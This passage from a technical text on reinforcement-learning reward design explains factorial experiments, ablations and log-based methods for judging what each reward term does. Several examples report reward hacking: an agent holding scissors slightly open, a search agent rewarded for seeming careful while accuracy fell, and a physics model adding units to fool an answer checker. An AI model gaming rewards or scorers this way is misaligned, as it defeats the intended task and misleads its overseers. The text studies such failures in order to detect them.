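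Suppose the weighted reaching total has a standard deviation of 9 between episodes, and the rest of the return is unrelated to it and has a standard deviation of 12. The return then has a standard deviation of √(9² + 12²) = 15. Doubling the reaching weight raises this to √(18² + 12²) = 21.6. To restore the old scale, the designer multiplies all the weights by 15/21.6, or 0.69. The reaching weight becomes 1.39 instead of 2, and the weight on pushing progress falls from 100 to 69. The standard deviations should come from one fixed set of old episodes, because otherwise the weights would depend on the results of the new runs.

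Alternatively, the designer can add a third group of runs with every original weight multiplied by 1.44. This group has the original balance and the new scale. Comparing it with the original group shows the effect of scale, and comparing it with the group whose reaching weight was doubled shows the effect of balance.

Few experiments separate the effect of a reward term's relative importance from the effect of larger rewards overall. In *Demystifying Reward Design*, training took 12 million steps to converge with a bonus weight of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. The delay might come from the larger rewards rather than from the bonus's greater relative importance.

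Malegaonkar and colleagues weighted two kinds of novelty bonus equally, at 0.03, but one averaged 0.0207 per step and the other 0.0020. A smaller bonus can still be just as effective. When they added a small penalty for stepping off the path, success fell to 0% for every network without a bonus, because the agents stopped exploring. Either bonus brought one network back to nearly 60%, although the first was 2.6 times as large per step as the penalty and the second only 0.3 times as large.

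### Eight combinations in 32 runs

A factorial experiment trains agents under every combination of the terms. As *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) recounts, Fisher and Yates developed the method for agricultural trials in the 1930s. Three terms that can each be on or off give eight combinations. The designer of the block-pushing arm could keep the effort and success terms in every reward, switch the other three on and off, and train four agents per combination. Suppose these are the average success rates:

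| Terms switched on | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Reaching | 20% |
| Progress | 40% |
| Smooth motion | 2% |
| Reaching and progress | 52% |
| Reaching and smooth motion | 12% |
| Progress and smooth motion | 44% |
| All three | 60% |

The average effect of a term is the mean of the four combinations that include it minus the mean of the four that don't. For reaching, this is 36 − 23 = 13 points:

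| Term | Average effect | Added to none | Removed from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | +13 | +14 | −16 |
| Progress | +39 | +34 | −48 |
| Smooth motion | 0 | −4 | −8 |

Every run helps to estimate all three average effects, because each term is on in 16 runs and off in the other 16. If σ is the spread between runs with the same reward, an average effect has a standard error of

σ × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.35σ

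Testing one term at a time with the same 32 runs means four groups of eight, one with the starting reward and one for each changed term. The standard error of each comparison is then

σ × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5σ

Giving 11 runs to the shared starting reward and seven to each of the other groups reduces the standard error only to 0.48σ. With a spread of 5 points, the standard error is 2.5 points for equal groups and 1.8 points for the factorial experiment. Matching the factorial experiment with equal groups would take 64 runs.

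The factorial experiment also reveals interactions. Smooth motion has an average effect of zero, but it adds 6 points when the progress term is on and subtracts 6 points when that term is off. The difference is 12 points, with a standard error of 0.71σ, or 3.5 points. This standard error is twice that of an average effect, so measuring the difference as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs.

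A designer who is certain to keep the progress term should use the 6-point gain and ignore the average of zero. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines the effects of a three-factor experiment as averages with adjustable weights, so a designer can give more weight to the combinations they might use.

Switching terms off shows whether they matter at all. To fine-tune a reward that already works, the designer can instead compare half and double each term's current weight. Fewer combinations will then fail completely, and the results will apply to rewards close to the current one.

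### Fewer combinations

The number of combinations doubles with every reward term, so the fourteen terms for the legged robot in *HORIZON* would give 16,384. A fractional factorial experiment tests only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

With three terms, for example, the designer could train with only four combinations: reaching alone, progress alone, smooth motion alone, and all three together. Eight runs for each would give the same standard error of 0.35σ. But from the success rates above, the estimated effect of reaching would be (20 + 60)/2 − (40 + 2)/2 = 19 points, not 13. The extra 6 points come from the interaction between progress and smooth motion, because in these combinations reaching is on exactly when those two are both on or both off. More runs would not remove this error.

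Larger fractions can avoid this problem. By running 32 suitably chosen combinations once each, a designer can estimate the average effects of all fourteen terms, free of interactions between any two of them. These interactions remain mixed up with one another. If a pair seems to interact, the designer can follow up with a full factorial experiment on a few terms.

Using the same seeds in every combination may make the comparisons slightly more precise, though the benefit is uncertain. The runs must also be the same length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards with three shared seeds. A reward for answer overlap plus format led with two of the seeds, in runs of 180 and 230 steps. With the third seed, answer overlap alone reached the highest score at step 310. Since that seed also had the longest runs, either the seed or the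 extra training could explain the different result.

### Changing the environment in the same experiment

An experiment can also vary start states, termination rules and graders, which may matter more than any reward weight. When Verma raised a search agent's turn limit to four, accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 points, more than from any reward change at that stage. The model could already do the task, but the old limit had cut it off. Changing the reward at the same time might have led Verma to attribute the gain to the reward.

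A designer who wants to change both the reward weights and the environment can train agents under all four combinations of old and new, then test every policy under the same conditions. The effects of these two changes are likely to interact too. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) analysed expert scores on 32 versions of the game Space Invaders, which combine five switches such as invisible invaders and fast bombs, and found that the effects of the switches depended strongly on one another.

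The designer can also randomize the environment for each training run, for example by changing the block's mass or the table's friction. The results then apply to a range of environments, but they vary more between runs. Training once with each reward weight in every version of the environment removes part of that variation.

### One policy for many weights

An alternative that needs less compute is to train a single policy that receives the weights as an extra input. At the start of each episode, the software draws new weights at random and uses them to calculate the reward, so one long training run covers thousands of weight settings. After training, the designer can enter any weights in the tested range and measure how often the policy succeeds.

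All these settings share one neural network from one run, and chance affects how that run turns out, so the designer still needs several runs to know how reliable the pattern is. The network may also smooth over a sudden change in behavior, such as the arm starting to rest against the block.

A more serious limit is that what the agent learns under one setting carries over to others. An arm that learns to push in episodes with a high progress weight can still push when that weight is zero, though it might never have learned if it had been trained separately with a weight of zero. The method therefore hides much of what a shaping term does, which is to help the agent learn in the first place. It works better for finding weights that change how a capable agent behaves, and the designer should confirm the important ones with separate runs.

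### The Causal Reward World Model

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) randomise weights on a large scale and use the results to guide a language model away from adding terms that sound relevant but don't help. In one task, two simulated hands have to lift a pot, and the language model rewards the pot's velocity, a signal so noisy that training fails. In another, the hands have to open a pair of scissors, and the language model rewards how far the scissors are open. The agent holds them slightly open and collects reward without finishing. Across 20 such tasks, 21.2% of the rewards from Eureka led to almost no learning, and 10.4% let the agent earn high reward while failing.

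The system, CRWM, learns from 14 of the tasks. Eureka and a similar method supply about 140 reward functions with three to eight terms each. For each function, the software draws 30 random sets of weights and trains an agent under each set, for a total of 4,200 runs. It records the agent's final score and, at each time step, the physical quantities that the terms are based on. Each set of weights is run with only one seed.

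One run per set of weights is a reasonable choice, because every run contributes to the estimated effect of every weight, as in a factorial experiment. But with only 30 runs per reward function, a weight's correlation with the score has to be at least 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the weight has to explain about 13% of the variation in the score. There is more data on terms that appear in many reward functions.

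CRWM then builds a graph with arrows between the quantities and to the score. A pretrained model for causal analysis makes an initial estimate of the graph from the random weights and the final scores. A second step adjusts the arrows to predict each logged time step from the one before. It penalises departures from the initial estimate, especially for the strongest arrows, and rules out loops. It also lets an arrow's strength vary with the situation, for example when a hand touches a ball.

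Finally, the language model gets the graph as a list of arrows. It must give a coefficient of zero to any term without a path to the score, which is how the system removes spurious terms.

### Results on unseen tasks

The average success rate was 85% on the six tasks that CRWM had not learned from. It was 92% for catching two objects at once and 87% for lifting the pot, the task with the misleading velocity term. Without the graph, the language model's rewards led to almost no success on the pot task. CRWM's results were similar to those of methods that revise their rewards over one to four rounds. CRWM needs no revision, but the language model still writes 16 rewards per task, so finding the best one takes 16 training runs.

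A graph built from all 20 tasks also helped with robot arms in another simulator, where success rates on three tasks were 64%, 89% and 80%. In recordings from a real robot, rewards written with the graph ranked successful attempts above failed ones in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without it. But Tien and colleagues found that a reward can rank recorded episodes well and still train a bad policy.

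Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing or replacing them:

| Version | Average success on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85% |
| No initial estimate from random weights | 36% |
| Arrows of fixed strength | 35% |
| Initial estimate as a rigid constraint | 38% |
| Graph guessed by the language model | 9% |

The first three changes lower performance by 49, 50 and 47 points. These drops total far more than the full system's 85%, so the parts evidently depend on one another and the drops can't be read as separate contributions. Removing the random-weight estimate greatly reduces performance, but keeping it as a rigid constraint reduces it nearly as much, so the experimental evidence wasn't enough by itself either.

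### How causal is the graph?

The random weights are interventions, so their effects on the score are causal. But Eureka and the other method chose the terms for each task, so the choice of terms was not random. A term that appears mostly in easy tasks will correlate with high scores even if its weight has no effect, unless the analysis compares runs within the same task.

The second step weakens the causal claim further, because it relies on which events followed which in the logs. A firm grip, for example, could affect both the velocity of a pot and its height a moment later, so velocity might predict height without causing it. In a ball-catching task, this step used observational evidence to change an estimate based on experiments. It removed ball velocity from the graph and added a new link for the impact penalty. These changes may be right, but only new training runs with and without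 the terms could show that.

Yang and colleagues compare training curves before and after pruning in nine tasks, and success improved after pruning. However, these were selected cases in which the original reward had failed, and a second attempt at a failed reward tends to look better anyway. The high success rates on unseen tasks show that the graph helps a language model write good rewards, but not that each arrow in the graph is correct.

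Collecting the data took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, which may be worthwhile for a laboratory with many similar tasks. A designer with one task would learn more about its reward terms from a 32-run factorial experiment.

### Verma's unfinished ablations

Language-model rewards have the same problem, and the experiments have smaller budgets. Verma's search agent had a reward with five components. The main one was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer's words match the reference answer. Another component rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and invalid tool calls.

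At first, Verma added the weighted components together. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model was earning reward for looking like a careful researcher. Later in the run, training collapsed, with answers running into the length limit. It collapsed again when the limit was doubled.

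Verma then made the other four components depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + g × (grounding − penalties), where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It is designed to create an interaction in the reward, so that good search behaviour earns credit only if the answer is at least partly right.

Verma planned two sets of ablations. The tests of the reward's overall structure ran to a conclusion:

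| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Collapsed with excessive searching, stopped at about step 600 |
| Components added without a gate | Kept training, but with worse results |
| Gate with a constant value | Worst of the structural changes |
| Gate kept, Clip-Cov switched off | Unstable, worse on questions that need several searches |

Clip-Cov is part of the learning algorithm and helps to control how much the model explores, so the last result concerns the learning setup.

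The tests of single terms were unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the search cost stopped at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty was still waiting to start. Verma reports this and calls the evidence for grounding moderate, but even that seems generous. The memory failure might mean that the model's outputs had become too long, but it might also have nothing to do with grounding.

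The F1-only run removed four components at once, so the collapse could be due to the loss of any of them or of several together. The finished tests are useful for deciding whether to use the whole package, but they offer little help with choosing the weight of any one term. A factorial experiment on the grounding term and two of the penalties could start with eight short runs, one per combination, and each average effect would be estimated from all eight runs.

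### Search without explanation

Sometimes the designer only wants good weights. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the terms and Bayesian optimisation to set their weights. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the weights. It then picks the weights with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, trains an agent, updates the model with the result and repeats. The system, URDP, runs more trials on rewards with unusual terms and keeps the weights with the highest observed score.

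A search that concentrates its trials around settings that scored well early on can be efficient, but the winning weights are hard to interpret. Those early scores were partly luck, and several weights change from one trial to the next. The highest score also tends to overstate how well its weights perform, because it was selected from many noisy scores (the winner's curse). If a weight makes no difference, the search still returns a precise value for it, which a designer could easily mistake for a finding.

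Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, goes further by tuning each term separately before combining them. This improved results by 12.4% on one benchmark and 8.7% on another, compared with tuning the whole reward at once. But tuning terms separately would give a misleading account of what they do whenever they interact. In the factorial example above, smooth motion lowers success by 4 points when tested alone and raises it by 8 when the other two terms are present.

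The best reward weights often depend on the learning rate and other algorithm settings, so it makes sense to tune them together. But a joint search doesn't show which change helped. Training with fresh seeds under all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new settings would show this, as well as whether the new weights help only with the new settings.

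## What can logs alone show about a reward term?

A designer who can't afford to retrain still has the logs. Logs can show that a term hardly affected training, expose errors in the reward or the agent, and suggest which weight to test first. They seldom give the effect of a weight on success, because they come from policies trained with the old weights. Six methods are available, and each answers a different question:

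| Method | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Among comparable episodes, do those with more of the component succeed more often? | The log contains every important confounder |
| Value decomposition | Which terms make the agent prefer one action to another? | The agent's value estimates are accurate |
| Off-policy evaluation | How often would some other, given policy succeed? | The logged policy sometimes takes the other policy's actions, and no hidden factor affects both actions and outcomes |
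| Shapley shares | How much of a total belongs to each of several terms that act together? | The designer knows the total for every combination of terms |
| Data attribution | Which training episodes produced a behaviour? | Leaving out an episode would change little else in training |
| Share of the learning signal | How much did a term contribute to the agent's updates? | Small contributions have small effects |

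### Adjusting for start state and training step

For the block-pushing arm, a regression might take the form

success = a + b₁ × reaching + b₂ × progress + b₃ × smooth motion + d × start distance + e × training step

Each b is the change in the success rate associated with one more unit of a component, among episodes with the same values for the other variables in the equation. Measuring the components over the first 20 steps avoids most of the problems with episode length.

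The equation assumes straight-line relationships. Stratifying avoids this assumption by comparing episodes only within groups, but it leaves fewer episodes for each comparison. Five ranges of start distance and five saved policies make 25 groups, so 1,000 episodes average 40 per group.

Regression works badly when terms move together, as reaching and progress probably do, since an arm that never reaches the block can't push it. The variance of an estimated b is proportional to

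1 / (n(1 − R²))

where n is the number of episodes and R² is the share of the component's variance that the other variables predict. If reaching and progress have a correlation of 0.95 and nothing else matters, 1 − R² is about 0.1, and the designer needs ten times as many episodes as with unrelated terms. With a correlation of 0.99, it takes 50 times as many. The regression can still estimate the combined effect of the two terms well. At a correlation of 0.95, however, the difference between their coefficients has a standard error six times that of their sum (with both terms on the same scale), so the log can't show which of the two matters.

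More episodes will eventually separate the effects of such terms if the regression equation is correct. If the equation is linear but the true relationship is curved, one term's coefficient may partly reflect the curve in the other term's effect, and the coefficients will then be misleading however many episodes there are.

Adjusting for problem difficulty can reverse a conclusion. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 language models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, under fixed limits on answer length. One of them, ProRL v2, finished 99% of its answers to physics problems within its limit, up from 45% for its starting model. Its accuracy on finished answers seemed to have fallen, lowering its score by 2.6 points. But the problems it newly finished were harder. On problems that both it and its starting model finished in at least seven of eight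 attempts, better accuracy added 2.3 points.

### Splitting the value function

Many agents learn Q-values, the estimated returns of their possible actions. When the reward is a weighted sum, the Q-value is one too:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₖQₖ(s, a)

Here Q₁ is the expected future total of the first component, and so on. The agent can learn each part separately. After moving from state s to state s′, it adjusts the estimate for component c towards

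r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the component's value at this step and a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in s′. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proved that, with a table of values and standard learning conditions, every part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

All components must use the same a⁺. An earlier method, HRA, used the best action for each component separately. In a small grid world, its agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the estimate for gold assumed that the agent would collect gold elsewhere, which it never did.

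To explain a choice between two actions, the designer subtracts their values component by component. Suppose pushing the block scores higher than waiting by 6 for progress, 4 for success and 1 for reaching, but lower by 1 for smooth motion and 2 for effort. The disadvantages total 3, so the advantage in progress outweighs them and is enough to explain the choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues include the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages in what they call a minimal sufficient explanation.

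They tried this on a simulated moon lander. Close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the shaping terms for speed and distance to the landing pad determined nearly everything. HRA also produced large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty, a problem the total Q-value would not have revealed. They traced these values to the optimiser, whose early errors grew as the agent learned from its own estimates.

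MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the approach to continuous actions such as motor torques. The agent's network has one output per component, and a measure called influence shows how much each component affects the next action. It is proportional to

wᵢ × ‖∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖

which is how steeply the component's weighted value changes as the action changes. A component with a large value has almost no influence if the agent gets that value whatever it does.

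The method revealed a fault in the lander's inputs. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait, so it couldn't predict when the reward would come. Adding the time since the lander stopped moving improved the predictions by supplying information that no change to the reward weights could have provided.

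MacGlashan and colleagues also followed a log analysis with a test. With a two-legged walker on an obstacle course, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training, and the agent often stood still. They suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. When they started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the walker made significantly more early progress over ten trials. They used the influence measure to choose which weight to change, but they needed new training runs to show that the change helped.

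The component values don't include the weights, so a designer can enter new weights and immediately recompute Q. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the recomputed Q still describes the old policy and doesn't predict what the agent will do after training on the new weights. Component values can also be hard for non-experts to use. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson et al. (2019) tested 124 people on their understanding of an agent in a strategy game. Only those who saw both the component values and a map of the agent's attention did significantly better than people given no explanation.

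### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy produced. A basic version gives each logged episode the weight

[π′(a₁|s₁) / π(a₁|s₁)] × [π′(a₂|s₂) / π(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π is the logged policy and π′ is the policy of interest. Episodes that π′ would produce more often count for more, and the weighted average of success estimates its success rate.

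The product of the ratios becomes unstable in long episodes. If each ratio averages 1 with a variance of 0.05, the average squared weight after 120 steps is 1.05¹²⁰, or about 350. Ten thousand logged episodes then contain about as much information as 29 episodes from π′.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues point out that hidden confounders also bias standard estimates. This is a serious concern with recordings of doctors or human drivers. It matters less for a simulated agent, whose actions depend only on inputs that the software can record and on random numbers.

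The designer can't learn what a new weight does from off-policy evaluation alone, even with a perfect estimate, because the method needs π′ as an input and only training produces π′. Once the designer has trained π′ in a simulator, running it for a thousand episodes is easier and more accurate than estimating its performance from logs. Off-policy evaluation is more useful when trying out a policy is dangerous or slow, as on a hospital ward. Language models trained with a penalty on drift are a partial exception to the need for training first, because the designer can estimate the effect of a small weight change from old answers.

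### Shapley shares

The share of a gain credited to each cause can depend on the order in which the causes are counted. On 75 hard training problems, Yang divided a model's improvement between finishing more answers and getting more of the finished ones right. The score is the product of these two rates, so part of the gain comes from both rising together. Finishing accounts for 71% of the gain if that joint part is credited to finishing, and 29% if it is credited to accuracy.

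The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components can be added. Here it splits the joint part evenly and gives finishing 50%. This convention is fair, but nothing in the data supports 50% over 71% or 29%.

When the return comes from an ordinary weighted sum, each term's Shapley share is its own weighted total, whatever order the terms are added in, so calculating the shares adds no information. In the successful block-pushing episode, the shares describe how the software added up the reward but don't explain why the block arrived.

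Each term's share of success would be more interesting, but calculating the shares requires the success rate after training with every combination of terms. In the invented results of the eight-combination experiment, the Shapley shares are 13.7 points for reaching, 39.7 for progress and 0.7 for smooth motion. Apart from rounding, they add up to the 54-point difference in success rate between training with no terms and training with all three. Like the average effects, they don't show how the terms interact.

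### Tracing behaviour to training data

Data attribution asks which training examples made a model behave as it does. The usual approach is to estimate what would have happened without a given example, using the model's gradients instead of retraining. In a single update, an episode changes a measure m, such as the probability of a correct answer, by approximately

η × (g · ∇m)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the episode's contribution to the update, and ∇m is the direction in which m rises fastest. If each advantage is a weighted sum over reward terms, g splits into one part per term, so a designer can estimate whether each term pushed the policy towards or away from success in that update.

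This method comes closer than the others to measuring the effect of a weight, but only for one step. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so leaving out an episode or changing a weight alters the next policy and therefore every later episode. The formula does not include these later changes.

Simpler ways of tracing a gain to its training data are prone to confounding. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and noted which of 160 hard ones earned reward in the second half of training. Each had an easier twin that needed the same physics. The model improved 9.6 points more on the twins of rewarded problems than on the other twins (95% interval 0.8 to 18.2), suggesting that the learning had transferred. But a model fine-tuned without any of these problems showed part of the same pattern, so differences between the problems explained some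 of the gap. Subtracting that part left 6.1 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 14.9.

Yang also intervened by training the model repeatedly on 60 hard problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems. The comparison isn't fair, because the 60 were chosen as problems the model could sometimes solve, but the result gives little support for transfer.

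### Share of the reward and share of the learning signal

A term can make up most of the reward and teach the agent nothing. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, and all eight earn a format bonus of 0.5. The bonus supplies 4 of the group's 6 points, or 67%. The group mean is 0.75, so a correct answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. Without the bonus, the mean would be 0.25 and these gaps would be the same, so the bonus doesn't affect the advantages. Doubling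 its weight wouldn't change them either.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general rule. A term's effective weight within a group is

set weight × (standard deviation of the term / standard deviation of the total reward)

Raising one weight also changes the standard deviation of the total, which changes the effective weights of all the other terms. Component averages like the ones Eureka reports don't show this, so a designer has to log how much each term varies among answers to the same prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful summary, the fraction of prompts on which the reward varies at all.

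Some reward terms can never affect training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that a bonus given to every answer in a group when any of them is correct has no effect under GRPO. The logged bonus will still rise as the model improves and will correlate well with success.

Conversely, a term with a tiny weight can supply the whole signal. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one scores slightly higher on style, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), one correct answer and seven wrong ones would produce the same values, even if the difference in style is only noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this.

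This may help explain why Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that models often concentrate on an objective that is much easier than the others, whatever the weights. Correctness provides no signal on prompts where every answer is wrong, and increasing its weight can't change that. *GDPO*, their paper, divides each component by its own standard deviation before adding them up, and recommends giving the easier reward only when the answer does well enough on the harder one. Normalising each component separately can still magnify trivial differences, and Verma lists it among the ideas that failed.

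When terms correlate, their shares of the signal again depend partly on convention. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the total reward includes the covariances between terms. If correctness has a weighted standard deviation of 0.4, grounding has one of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.8, the total variance is 0.16 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.064 = 0.328. Grounding's share is 12% if it gets none of the covariance contribution, 51% if it gets all of it, and 32% if the two terms split it evenly.

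The shares of reward variance also change during training. In Yang's physics run, whether an answer was finished explained 48% of the variance within groups early on and 21% later. A format bonus that every answer earns at step 1,000 may have taught the model the format in the first 50 steps. The designer therefore needs logs from the whole run to judge whether a term is inert.

### An inert milestone and a gamed scorer

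Yang's first physics runs included a milestone reward for intermediate results. It was zero 96.7% of the time and accounted for 4.7% of the advantage mass, a measure of how much a term contributes to the advantages. It never flipped the sign of an advantage, though *GDEPO* (2026) proves that auxiliary terms can. For example, if seven of eight answers are correct and six of them earn a style bonus of 0.5, the other correct answer scores 1, below the group mean of 1.25, so training makes it less likely.

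Yang judged the milestone reward inert from these figures. This conclusion is reasonable, and probably the most useful kind that logs can support, since it required no extra training, but it isn't quite proven. A rare term can matter without flipping any signs if it supplies a signal on problems where every answer fails and the other terms give none. The designer can check for this by calculating the term's share separately for those problems. The conclusion also applies only to the weight and milestones used in these runs, so a milestone reward that fired more often could behave differently.

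A different reward shows that a log can mislead when the scorer is faulty. Yang rewarded wrong answers if another model judged that they set up the physics correctly. In a small pilot, nothing changed. At full scale, the score rose by 99%, but the gain was false because the model had learned to add the units that the answer checker required. Collecting more episodes or adjusting for problem difficulty would still have shown the rise. Exposing such an error takes a second scorer or a look at the answers themselves. When a reward rises while test results fall, Verma similarly advises checking the reward components first and auditing what the model is doing.

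In another experiment, Yang had the model write out the physical set-up before solving the problem, and rewarded the quality of that section. Under a strict judge, the quality score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Among answers to the same problem, however, those with more complete set-ups were correct only 3.0 points more often, with an interval from −2.8 to 5.8, which is little evidence that rewarding set-ups would improve accuracy. On new problems, the trained model scored 0.202, and a model trained without the set-up reward scored 0.238. The set-up reward was tested in only one run, so the lower score may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

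Checks like these take little effort, so it makes sense to do them before planning an experiment. If the logs show that two of five terms were inert throughout training, a full factorial experiment on the remaining three needs eight combinations instead of 32.
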